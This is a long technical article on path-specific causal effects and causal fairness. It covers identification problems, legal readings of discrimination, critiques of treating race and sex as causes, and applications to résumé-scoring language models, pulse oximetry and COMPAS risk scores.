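Every experiment gives the same results in both models. If we set $X$, $W$ is a fair coin, $M$ matches it and $Y$ is 1. If we set $W$, $M$ matches it and $Y$ is 1. If we set $M$, $W$ is still a fair coin, so it matches $M$ half the time. If we set both $W$ and $M$, they alone determine $Y$.

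Now $X$ changes from 0 to 1, but the change travels only along $X \to W \to Y$. The arrow from $W$ to $M$ is off, so $M$ takes the reference value $W_0$, while $Y$ receives the new value $W_1$ directly.

| | $U$ | $M$ copies $W_0$ | $Y$ receives $W_1$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome was 1 before the change, so the effect along this path is zero in model 1 and −1 in model 2. Independent noise terms do not help, because $W_0$ and $W_1$ are two responses of one variable and share the same coin. As with the two firms with even hiring rates, the average effect of $X$ on $W$ is zero in both models, but in model 2 it flips $W$ in every single case. (The proof by Avin and colleagues uses a less extreme pair, in which the probability that the outcome is 1 comes to 1 in one model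 and 5/6 in the other.)

Stronger assumptions about the equations can make a path-specific effect computable despite a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues note that assuming a linear model is enough. In the rating example, the degree is a recanting witness for the path $A \to M \to W \to Y$, but the effect of −2 depended only on how many points the degree was worth at each stage. Because those points add up, a researcher needs only the average difference in degrees between men and women, not how each person's two potential degrees are related.

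Even the natural indirect effect through a single mediator can have a recanting witness. If the interview score is the mediator, for example, the degree confounds the score and the rating because it influences both, and sex influences the degree. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, explain that researchers must adjust for the degree to remove the confounding, but the adjustment also blocks the part of the indirect effect that runs through the degree to the interview. The narrower effect along $A \to W \to Y$ is still identifiable. The adjustment problem matters in practice because anything a cause affects may influence both later mediators and the outcome.

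When some common causes are hidden, the absence of a recanting witness is still necessary for computing a path-specific effect from data, but no longer sufficient. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives a procedure for this case that finds a formula for the effect within a subgroup whenever one exists. The paper includes a graph in which the nested counterfactual can be computed from the data for the whole population but not for people with a given background. This matters for fairness because someone may want to limit an effect within a particular group, and an estimate for the whole population may not apply to that group.

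### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

Critics object to relying on an assumption that no experiment could test. In 1986, James Robins proposed an alternative class of causal models that impose independence only between potential responses under the same intervention. These single-world models allow the athletics example, which Pearl's models with independent noise exclude. A researcher who accepts only single-world assumptions can still compute total and controlled effects, but generally not natural ones.

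Many researchers use natural effects anyway. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit of quantification* (2026) accepts the objections but defends natural effects as descriptive quantities that are not meant to prescribe an intervention. The athletics example also suggests that the danger is limited. For no experiment to detect its influence, athletics had to affect degrees only among men and hiring only among women. A trait that affected both the degree and the hiring decision within one sex would be an ordinary confounder, and an experiment that assigned degrees at random could reveal it. Still, a study of discrimination could plausibly involve traits that matter for only one sex at each stage.

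Robins, Thomas Richardson and Ilya Shpitser offer an interventionist reply based on the direct component $A^Y$ and the indirect component $A^M$ of separable effects. They replace $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$ with the outcome under an ordinary intervention, in a single world, that sets $A^Y=a$ and $A^M=a'$.

To compute its result from records, in which the two components always agree, we need two conditions. The mediator must not depend on $A^Y$ once we know $A^M$, and the outcome must not depend on $A^M$ once we know $A^Y$ and the mediator. The mediation formula then follows, with the same terms as before. The difference, as *Bounds for causal mediation effects* explains, is that researchers could in principle check these conditions in a future trial with four groups, one for each combination of the components.

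Researchers could run part of that trial on the hiring firm by sending it real men's applications under women's names. If sex affects the firm directly only through the name, the result is the hiring rate for applicants with men's degrees whom the firm treats as women. In the athletics example, that rate would be 0.30, which would show that the predicted 0.20 is wrong.

Splitting the cause into components does not make an effect with a recanting witness computable from data. In the two-model example, both paths begin with the only arrow leaving $X$. Whatever components $X$ has, $W$ takes one value in any given intervention, and that value affects both $M$ and $Y$. Separate components can only distinguish effects along paths that leave the cause by different arrows. The edge g-formula covers the same effects, so researchers can compute largely the same effects under the interventionist and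 counterfactual approaches, though the two approaches give the numbers different meanings.

Nabi and Benkeser think a cause can credibly be split in some carefully engineered settings, such as trials of a vaccine with one constituent that produces immunity and another that produces side effects. They find splitting other causes more contentious, but add that natural effects can be just as hard to interpret in those cases. They propose keeping the natural effect and finding a trait, fixed before treatment, that determines what the mediator would be under the reference value. In a vaccine trial with infection as the mediator, people with the trait would be those who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. The natural direct effect then becomes an average of controlled direct effects, with infection fixed as present for people with the trait and absent for everyone else. This avoids referring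 to a second world, but it requires that the vaccine never cause an infection and that the trait predict infection without error. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings.

### What remains when identification fails

If the data do not determine an effect, they may still restrict it to a range. The bounds of that range are valid if the effect cannot lie outside them, and sharp if the effect could equal either one. A general method for binary variables starts by listing every way a person could respond. With one mediator, the mediator can respond to the cause in 4 ways and the outcome can respond to the cause and mediator in 16, which makes 64 types of person. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the mixtures of types that fit the data and make the effect as large or as small as possible.

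For the hiring firm, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions about the degree and the decision | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| No hidden confounding, cross-world independence | −0.20 |
| No hidden confounding, and a degree never costs a woman an offer | −0.30 to −0.10 |
| No hidden confounding | −0.40 to 0 |
| Hidden confounding possible | −0.40 to +0.425 |

The range in the third row follows from limits on how much the groups can overlap. The firm would hire 30 percent of applicants if it treated all of them as women with degrees, and 10 percent if it treated all of them as women without degrees. Half of the applicants would have a degree as men. The nested rate is highest, at 0.40, if that half includes everyone the firm would hire with a degree and the other half includes everyone it would hire without one. The rate is lowest, at zero, if the two halves are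 swapped. Subtracting the men's rate of 0.40 gives a range of −0.40 to 0.

In the second row, a modest assumption about individuals settles the sign of the effect but leaves its size uncertain by a factor of three. In the last row the sign is undetermined, so the records alone could not establish that the firm directly disadvantages women. Splitting the cause does not narrow this last range, because *Bounds for causal mediation effects* proves that with hidden confounding of mediator and outcome, the sharp bounds on separable effects are the same as those on natural effects.

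Another option is to estimate a different effect. In 2023, Iván Díaz introduced a form of interventional effect that replaces one of the witness's two conflicting values with a random draw, the "recanting twin". These effects are identifiable, and they are zero whenever the path transmits nothing for anyone. However, they can also be zero when the path does transmit an effect. In the two-model example, an independent draw matches $W$ half the time whatever the value of $X$, so the substitute effect is zero in both models, even though the path changes every outcome in one of them.

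Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared the substitute with the natural path-specific effect in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. The two had opposite signs in 5 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 percent. These settings were deliberately non-linear and let a path help some people and harm others, so the percentages do not estimate error rates in published studies. If each path works in the same direction for everyone, the signs agree. In a linear model of the outcome without interaction between the witness and the later mediator, the two effects are equal. Le and colleagues also derive bounds on the gap for binary outcomes, which a researcher can compute before relying on the substitute. Disagreement depended mainly on the correlation between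 the witness's values under the two treatments, which cannot be estimated from data.

Wu and colleagues show that two measured proxies can take the place of an unmeasured witness. Given the witness, the cause and the background, the first proxy must carry no further information about the later mediator or the outcome. Given the witness and the background, the second proxy must be unrelated to the cause, the first proxy and the later mediator. The proxies must also reflect the witness in enough detail, which for categorical variables means having at least as many categories as the witness. The method constructs a function of the second proxy that reproduces, on average, how the outcome depends on the witness. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxies to address unmeasured confounding more generally. Both papers target the effect that runs from the cause straight to the later mediator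 and on to the outcome, which would be identifiable with complete measurements. The full indirect effect through that mediator, including the part that passes through the witness, remains unidentifiable.

Even an identifiable average effect does not determine how many people a path harms. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, describe two equally large groups. A treatment harms the first group directly and benefits it through the mediator, and does the opposite to the second. Nobody is worse off overall, yet each path harms half of the population. At the hiring firm, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of −0.20, but the share of men who would lose an offer if the firm treated them as women could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent. If the share is 20 percent, no man would gain an offer, whereas if it is 40 percent, the firm would reject every man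 it now hires and give offers to another 20 percent of men.

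## Which causal paths count as discrimination

The firm's direct effect of −0.20 measures influence along a path. Whether that influence is discrimination is a further question, partly legal and partly moral. Pearl, in his textbook, and later Nabi and Shpitser base their answers on one sentence in a US court ruling, which they interpret as a description of the natural direct effect.

### From a court ruling to the natural direct effect

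Bethlehem Steel dismissed Cathy Carson before her probationary period ended. Carson, the supervisor who dismissed her and the worker who replaced her were all white, but she sued for race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The trial court thought that a white replacement ruled out her claim. In *Cathy Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning. The judges wrote that the central question in any such case is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and "everything else had remained the same". Carson still lost, because the company described her as a mediocre employee who could not get along with her co-workers, and she had too little evidence that the real reason was race.

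The judges gave the example of an employer that ranks its staff every year and keeps black workers only if they are in the top quarter, but white workers if they are in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same rank would have kept.

Nabi and Shpitser translate the sentence phrase by phrase. For a woman whom a firm has turned down, $a'$ stands for "woman" and $a$ for "man". Imagining her as a man sets the cause, sex, to $a$. Keeping everything else the same leaves her qualifications at $M_{a'}$, the value they have when sex is $a'$. The outcome is then $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$, and comparing it with $Y_{a'}$ gives the natural direct effect.

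On this reading, the reference value is the complainant's own sex, so the relevant direct effect for the women who applied to the hiring firm is +0.15, not −0.20.

For a single complainant, the counterfactual $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$ reduces to $Y_{a,m}$, the decision on the same file from a man, because her qualifications as a woman are the ones in her file. At the firm, a woman with a degree has a 30 percent chance of an offer and a man with a degree has a 60 percent chance. The 60 percent applies to her only if outcomes for men with degrees are a good guide to how the firm would have treated her had she been a man, which is the cross-world assumption again.

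Replacing the effect on one employee with an average causes further problems. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, invent a startup that favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half of the applicants are older, so the two effects cancel and the natural direct effect is zero, even though sex affects every applicant's chances. The Seventh Circuit, repeating the Supreme Court, said that discrimination laws "protect persons, not classes", and by that standard a zero average is no defence. An analyst could calculate a separate effect for each age group, but *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the finer the groups, the more likely it is that data alone cannot determine the effect.

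The words "same action" are also narrower than the statute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that Title VII requires only that sex be a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. Suppose a firm takes one point off every woman's score and a particular woman falls three points short. The firm would have rejected her as a man too, so sex had no effect on the decision, but it was still a factor in it. An analyst can capture this by using the score, rather than the decision, as the outcome, so the choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of path.

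### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The ruling concerned a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute. US law also recognises disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. The Seventh Circuit's question is therefore not central to every discrimination case, although the court wrote "any".

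Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment with the direct effect, and disparate impact with indirect and spurious effects, except where business necessity justifies them. Spurious effects are associations due to confounding. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) instead places direct, indirect and path-specific effects under disparate treatment, and associates disparate impact with criteria that compare the overall outcomes of groups.

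Neither version fits the law closely. Disparate treatment depends on the employer's reasons, whereas a direct arrow means only that the graph has no variable between the cause and the outcome. A firm that rejects graduates of women's colleges to avoid hiring women intentionally treats women differently. But if the graph includes the applicant's college, the effect of sex on hiring runs through that variable, and the direct effect can be zero.

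Path-specific effects fit disparate impact less well, because the relevant cause in law is the challenged practice, not race or sex. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing in Texas to show that plaintiffs must connect the disparity causally to that practice. Suppose a firm uses a strength test that few women pass. Dropping the test would not get more women hired if the firm switched to an endurance test that is just as hard on women. More women would be hired if they had men's scores on the strength test, and only this second difference would be an effect of sex along a path.

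### Berkeley admissions under the competing criteria

Nearly every paper on causal fairness discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount, the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. But within departments, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. A larger share of women than men had applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

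Plečko and Bareinboim use a version of the data with a gap of 14 percentage points, which they reproduce with a small model. In this model, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to the sciences. The sciences admit 80 percent of applicants, and the arts and humanities admit 10 percent, regardless of sex. The university therefore admits 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women. They also build a rival model in which the university ignores the department and admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The gap is again 14 points, but all of it is now a direct effect of sex. The gap alone cannot distinguish the two models, though a breakdown by department would. The rest of this comparison uses the first model, in which sex affects admission only through the department.

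Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define discrimination using two path-specific effects. Direct discrimination is the effect along the arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision. In their loan example, this is the change in black applicants' approvals if the bank were told they were white. Indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths that contain a "redlining attribute", meaning one whose use the decision-maker cannot justify. In the same example, ZIP code is a redlining attribute and income is not. They find discrimination when either effect exceeds a threshold, such as 5 percentage points, in favour of either group.

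At Berkeley, the direct effect is zero, so the verdict depends entirely on how the analyst classifies choice of department. Indirect discrimination is also zero if department is classed as a legitimate basis for decisions, but it is 14 points, well over the threshold, if department is classed as a redlining attribute.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*, needs no such label. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would be the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different, with all the consequences of that difference included. For a decision $\hat Y$, a person with attribute $a'$ and other recorded characteristics $x$, and every alternative $a$, it requires

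$$P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a') = P(\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a')$$

Both sides describe the same person, because both condition on what is known about them. Suppose a woman applied to the arts and humanities at Berkeley, where her chance of admission is 10 percent. In the model, 20 percent of all women would have applied to the sciences instead if they had been men, and none would have switched the other way. Half of all women apply to the arts, so 40 percent of those applicants would have switched. The chance of admission in the sciences is 80 percent, so as a man she would have had a 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38 percent chance of admission. The decision is therefore not counterfactually fair to her. It is fair to a woman who applied to the sciences, because she would have applied there as a man too.

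Kusner and colleagues do not accept this verdict. In their supplement, they judge the higher rejection rate of women acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of course. They write that free will "overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to the difference. They therefore offer a weaker, path-dependent version of their criterion, which lets a university use the course an applicant chose but forbids it from using sex directly.

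The full criterion can also conflict with the Seventh Circuit's question. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car's redness equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race, and expected claims are \$100 per point of aggressiveness. A member of that race with an aggressiveness of 2 drives a car with a redness of 3. If the insurer ignores race and charges \$100 per point of redness, this driver pays \$300 but would have paid \$200 as a member of another race, so ignoring race makes the price unfair. To be counterfactually fair, the insurer must subtract the extra point for members of that race, so that the driver pays \$200 either way.

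If the driver's race had been different and everything else, including the car, had remained the same, as in the court's question, the fair price would have been \$300. Race has a direct effect of \$100 on the fair price and an indirect effect that cancels it. An insurer can therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness only by using race explicitly, which the doctrine of disparate treatment forbids.

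Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, change the sensitive attribute along the unfair paths only. They regard the effect through choice of department at Berkeley as "not unfair", so the model's admissions pass. In the rival model, where the whole gap is direct, they fail. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, put this into a general form. With $\pi$ for the unfair paths, $\bar\pi$ for the others and $o$ for the known facts about a person or group, the effect is

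$$PCE_\pi(a, a' \mid o) = P(\hat y_{a \mid \pi,\; a' \mid \bar\pi} \mid o) - P(\hat y_{a'} \mid o)$$

and fairness requires it to be zero, or at least below a threshold. Most of the other criteria are special cases. Including all paths and all the known facts about a person gives counterfactual fairness, while including only the direct arrow and no facts gives the average direct effect. The formula also covers a combination that Wu and colleagues say nobody had studied, indirect discrimination against a particular person. For the woman in the arts, this comes to 28 points, if the path through her department is unfair.

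None of these criteria covers an association that isn't an effect of the sensitive attribute at all. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a decomposition of the observed gap that does, and Plečko and Bareinboim build on it:

$$P(y \mid a) - P(y \mid a') = \underbrace{P(y_{a,M_{a'}} \mid a') - P(y_{a'} \mid a')}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{P(y_a \mid a') - P(y_{a,M_{a'}} \mid a')}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{P(y_a \mid a) - P(y_a \mid a')}_{\text{spurious}}$$

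Here $a$ stands for men and $a'$ for women. The direct part measures how women's outcomes would change if the decision treated them as men, and the indirect part measures the further change if the mediator also took the value it would have had if they were men. The spurious part compares actual men with women after both changes, when everything that sex affects has been switched. Any remaining difference must come from something that preceded sex or race. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, software in Broward County, Florida, classes non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Part of that gap may exist because the groups differ in age, which race doesn't cause.

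| Criterion | What changes along with sex | Result in the first Berkeley model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing else | 0 |
| Indirect discrimination, department unjustified (Zhang and colleagues) | Department | 14 points |
| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | Everything sex affects | Violated: 10 against 38 percent for a woman in the arts |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness (Chiappa and Gillam) | Nothing, since the path through department is fair | Satisfied |
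| Three-part split (Plečko and Bareinboim) | One part at a time | Direct 0, indirect 14, spurious 0 |

Whether an influence is indirect or spurious depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from race to ZIP code, while Plečko and Bareinboim give ZIP code as an example of a variable that the sensitive attribute does not influence. Redlining, in which a bank refuses loans by neighbourhood, is therefore indirect discrimination in the first graph and spurious association in the second. A path-specific effect would capture it only in the first, because the second has no directed path from race through ZIP code.

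### Who decides that a path is unfair

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths "domain specific", and the judgements in their examples do not come from data. A physical fitness test may be appropriate for a construction job but not for an accounting job, so the path from sex through the test to hiring is fair in the first case and unfair in the second, even if the numbers are identical. But they consider it unfair for a construction firm to count an applicant's children against her.

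In law, whoever defines business necessity partly decides which causal paths count as discrimination. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) compares several definitions on a dataset with one set of confounders and one set of mediators. It exempts neither, either or both sets as business necessities and removes the effects that are not exempt. With no exemptions, rates of positive predictions were closest to equal across groups (statistical parity), but the predictions were furthest from predictive parity, under which a given prediction is equally accurate for every group. Exempting everything except the direct effect should favour predictive parity instead. The two criteria thus correspond to different lists of permitted paths.

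The hardest cases involve mediators that past injustice has shaped. Zhang and colleagues treat income as a legitimate basis for lending, and explain the resulting racial gap by saying that some groups "tend to be under-paid". If so, their incomes result from unfair treatment, though not by the bank.

Kusner and colleagues take the opposite view in a similar case. In their example, some employers refuse to hire people of a certain race, and people without jobs default on their loans more often. A bank that predicts defaults perfectly would be passing on the employers' prejudice, so under counterfactual fairness it may not base its lending on those predictions. Kusner and colleagues concede that this may sound unfair to the bank, which would have to lend at rates that don't match the borrowers' chances of success. The disagreement is over whether a decision-maker who didn't cause an injustice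 may pass it on. A causal graph can show that the bank is doing so, but not whether the bank should bear the cost of stopping.

The same disagreement arises in the Berkeley admissions case. The path from sex to department to admission has two arrows, and different people are responsible for each. Applicants choose departments, perhaps after years of hearing that mathematics is for boys, and the university decides how many places each department has. Someone could accept the applicants' choices as free and still ask why the departments that women prefer have so few places.

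Chiappa and Gillam note that once the arrow into a mediator is unfair, every later step on that path is unfair too, even if it would be fair on its own. Adding variables to the graph can sometimes let us judge only part of an effect unfair, instead of all or none of it. Suppose we add a variable for whether a school steered an applicant away from science, and regard that steering as unfair but the applicant's own interests as fair. If steering accounts for 15 of the 20 points by which men and women differ in applying to the sciences, then 10.5 of the 14 points in admissions are unfair.

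However, the paths people consider unfair may split from the permitted ones at a recanting witness. In the loan example, suppose income also affects where people can afford to live. The path from race to income to loan is permitted, while the path from race to income to ZIP code to loan is redlining. A regulator could therefore define the unfair paths reasonably and still be unable to measure their effect from data without further assumptions.

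### Whether race and sex can be causes of this kind

All these criteria compare a person with a version of the same person who has a different race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this comparison rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. Their argument has the following steps:

1. To separate the effects along different paths, an analyst must be able to change one causal mechanism while leaving the others as they are. This property is called modularity.
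2. A graph with separate arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission therefore assumes that sex would remain the same thing, with the same influence on admissions, even if it had nothing to do with who applies where.
3. But sex as a social category consists partly of such patterns. They do not follow from it as effects, because they help to make it what it is.
4. Changing the patterns changes the category, so there is no "sex on its own" whose separate effect we could measure.
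5. The distinction between direct and indirect effects therefore cannot tell us what is discriminatory.

They support the third step with a comparison to religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic, not an effect of it. Asking for the effect of Catholicism with the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection held constant is like asking how a water molecule behaves without one of its hydrogen atoms, when what remains is a hydroxide ion with different properties.

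They also ask us to suppose that an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't discrimination of the kind that worries us in the case of sex, because attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as a type, rejecting them would become discrimination. They conclude that the social patterns must be part of the category.

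Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They argued that social categories such as race often may not allow the changes that counterfactual fairness requires, and that the method can rely on an incoherent theory of what these categories are.

The earlobe argument shows that social patterns help to explain why rejecting someone for her sex is a distinctive wrong, but that claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion. It could be true even if sex caused the rejection in the ordinary way and the patterns were the background that made it harmful. Similarly, being at the top of a staircase makes a shove more harmful, though the staircase isn't part of the shove.

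The second step is also open to question, because it matters whether we change one person or a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe what happens, but they reply that such changes leave the social meaning of Catholicism untouched. This is an advantage for the court's question. Putting a man's name on one woman's application to the mathematics department leaves everyone else's applications, and the meaning of sex, as they were. A natural direct effect averages the effects of such changes, made to one applicant at a time, and doesn't require us to describe a society in which men and women apply to the same departments. The objection has more force against the indirect effect. To say which department a woman would have chosen as a man, we have to imagine a different upbringing, which we can't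 do by editing her application.

One reply to the objection is to intervene on perceived race or sex. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Zhang and colleagues' instruction to the bank is an intervention of the same kind. Names have social meanings, so the effect still includes the employer's associations, such as those between men and mathematics. This reply answers the objection for the direct effect of a decision-maker's perception, but not for paths through schooling, income or neighbourhood.

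The other reply treats race as a bundle of parts, an idea developed by the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow in 2016. Kusner and colleagues describe an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, such as changing a name, a neighbourhood or a school. Each may be possible even though nobody could carry out all of them together. As with separable effects, each part must act separately from the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the parts of a social category act separately. An experiment could test this for some parts. If a name has the same effect on an employer whatever address appears beneath it, the name and address are separable, at least for that employer.

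*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) addresses part of the criticism. Situation testing compares a complainant with similar people from another group. If a woman who earns \$40,000 is refused a loan, the usual test compares her with men who earn \$40,000. The paper follows Kohler-Hausmann's idea of "fairness given the difference" and lets the other characteristics change along with sex. If the causal model implies that she would have earned \$50,000 as a man, the paper compares her with men who earn \$50,000. This accounts for the fact that the same income can mean different things for a man and a woman. But the method still needs a causal model in which sex can change, and it counts the path through income as part of the complaint, which a bank would dispute.

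The exchange has continued among philosophers, with Naftali Weinberger defending the causal approach in 2022 and Hu renewing the criticism in 2024. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) identifies the assumption behind the dispute, that race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular. The paper instead models race as a high-level variable that summarises many lower-level features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Changing someone's race then means changing those features to a pattern that counts as another race. The modeller must state which features belong to the pattern, and others can challenge the list.

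The list of features that make up sex as a social category can change the conclusion about discrimination. In the first Berkeley model, the direct effect is zero if choice of department is an effect of sex. If choice of department is instead one of the features on the list, changing an applicant's sex also means changing the department, and the whole 14-point gap becomes direct.

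## Measuring and removing effects along unfair paths

Once someone has drawn a causal graph and decided which paths are unfair, they can try to measure the effect along those paths and then remove it. Researchers have recently measured such effects in hiring software, intensive care and criminal justice. In all three cases, working out what the estimated effect includes takes some care.

### Language models that score résumés

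In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested whether AI models that score résumés favour men or women, and through which causal paths. Real résumés rarely come with a record of the applicant's sex and race, so they generated 60,884 artificial ones for five occupations, including nurses, accountants and construction labourers. They drew sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household study, and picked names by their frequency in official records. This preserved correlations found in the US workforce, which earlier tests broke by inserting demographic details by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, four language models scored the text, and four models that accept images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photo of the applicant.

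The graph has three routes from sex to the score. One runs through education and experience, which Yu and colleagues treat as business necessity. Another runs through the applicant's name and home state, which they treat as redlining. They count any remaining effect as direct. The two sets of mediators may influence each other, so the size of each effect can depend on which set changes first. Yu and colleagues therefore average over both orders.

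These are the estimates for three of the language models on accountants' résumés, in points, with positive numbers favouring men:

| Model | Total | Direct | Name and state | Education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 3.37 | −3.05 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 2.22 | −2.63 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |

For sex and race combined, Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not state the attribute. They conclude that the models infer the attribute from clues such as names and then use it. But names are mediators in this graph, so an effect through the name should appear in the third column, not the second. Yu and colleagues also wrote the résumés by fixed rules from the listed variables alone, so no path from sex is truly direct.

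The direct effect could come from details that the estimation discards, since it groups first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and states into four regions, while the models receive the actual name and state. The direct effect could also be an error, because separating it from the name effect requires scores for women with male-typical names and men with female-typical ones, and there are few of either. In the table, the two effects have opposite signs and largely cancel, leaving +0.3, −0.4 and −1.0 points. Adding them therefore seems safer, in which case most of the men's advantage comes from education and experience.

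The same doubt applies to the most striking pattern in the paper, discrimination hidden by cancellation, which Yu and colleagues found in 6 of 120 tests. For construction labourers, Mistral 7B showed no clear total effect, but a direct effect of −2.43 and an effect through name and state of +2.43. We would expect such a close match if the method could not separate the two paths. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the method recovers a bias deliberately planted in a model.

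The photos give better evidence of a direct effect because they show the applicant's sex and race without relying on any of the mediators. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. All the models tested are several generations old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

### Oxygen readings in intensive care

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. It tends to read too high on dark skin, so a Black patient's oxygen can be dangerously low while the reading looks safe. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how this error affects the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They used 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston.

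The path of interest runs from race to the oxygen measurements, $V$, and on to ventilation. Race can also act through other measurements taken after admission, $W$, such as laboratory results and temperature, or directly. With $x_1$ for Black and $x_0$ for white, the effect is

$$E[Y_{x_1}] - E[Y_{x_1,\,V_{x_0,\,W_{x_1}}}]$$

The second term describes patients whom doctors treat as Black and who have the laboratory results of Black patients but the oxygen measurements that white patients with the same laboratory results would have had.

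This path lowered the share of patients put on a ventilator by only 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 in Boston. It lengthened ventilation by 2.3 hours (95 percent interval 2.2 to 2.5) in the national data and by 7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may draw on enough other information when deciding whether to ventilate, so that the oximeter's bias mainly affects how long ventilation lasts.

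However, $V$ includes the oximeter reading and the result of a more accurate blood test, not only the device's error (the gap between the two). If Black and white patients differ in their true oxygen levels, the effect of that difference is also counted along this path. The 7.4 hours are therefore the effect through all of these measurements, and the effect of the device's error alone could be smaller or larger.

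Zhang and colleagues state that the effect is identifiable only if no hidden variable influences both $W$ and $V$. They adjust only for age, sex and general health scores from before admission, and the severity of a patient's lung disease is an obvious candidate for such a hidden variable. The narrow intervals reflect sampling error and would be just as narrow if the graph were wrong.

### Two causal graphs for COMPAS

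COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. They ran an algorithm that searches for causal graphs consistent with the correlations in the data, then used background knowledge to choose among them, for example by ruling out arrows from a criminal record to race.

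Their graphs allow hidden common causes, so many of the effects are not identifiable. Instead, they draw thousands of structural causal models that reproduce the data, compute the effect in each, and report the interval that contains the middle 95 percent. This is feasible because a hidden variable needs only a limited number of states. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough to reproduce any combination of the data and the effect. The intervals contained the true values in a simulation, but they are weaker than sharp bounds because some models that fit the data give effects outside them. How many do so depends on how the sampler weights the models.

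The graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction, and the spurious effect is the whole difference in the rate of high scores between Black defendants and others. That difference is 25.4 percentage points, which anyone can compute from the data without a causal model. Rho and colleagues put the spurious effect between 23.5 and 27.7 points. For age and sex, where separating the effects does require a causal model, the intervals are wide. The indirect effect of being male, for instance, lies between −5.8 and +17.4 points.

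Nabi and Shpitser used data from the same county but drew a graph with an arrow from race to the outcome and a path through prior convictions. Using a model that approximates COMPAS scores, they estimated that a white defendant's odds of being predicted to reoffend would be 2.1 times as high if he were Black with the same convictions. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so this "direct" effect must run through inputs that their graph leaves out, such as family history and social status.

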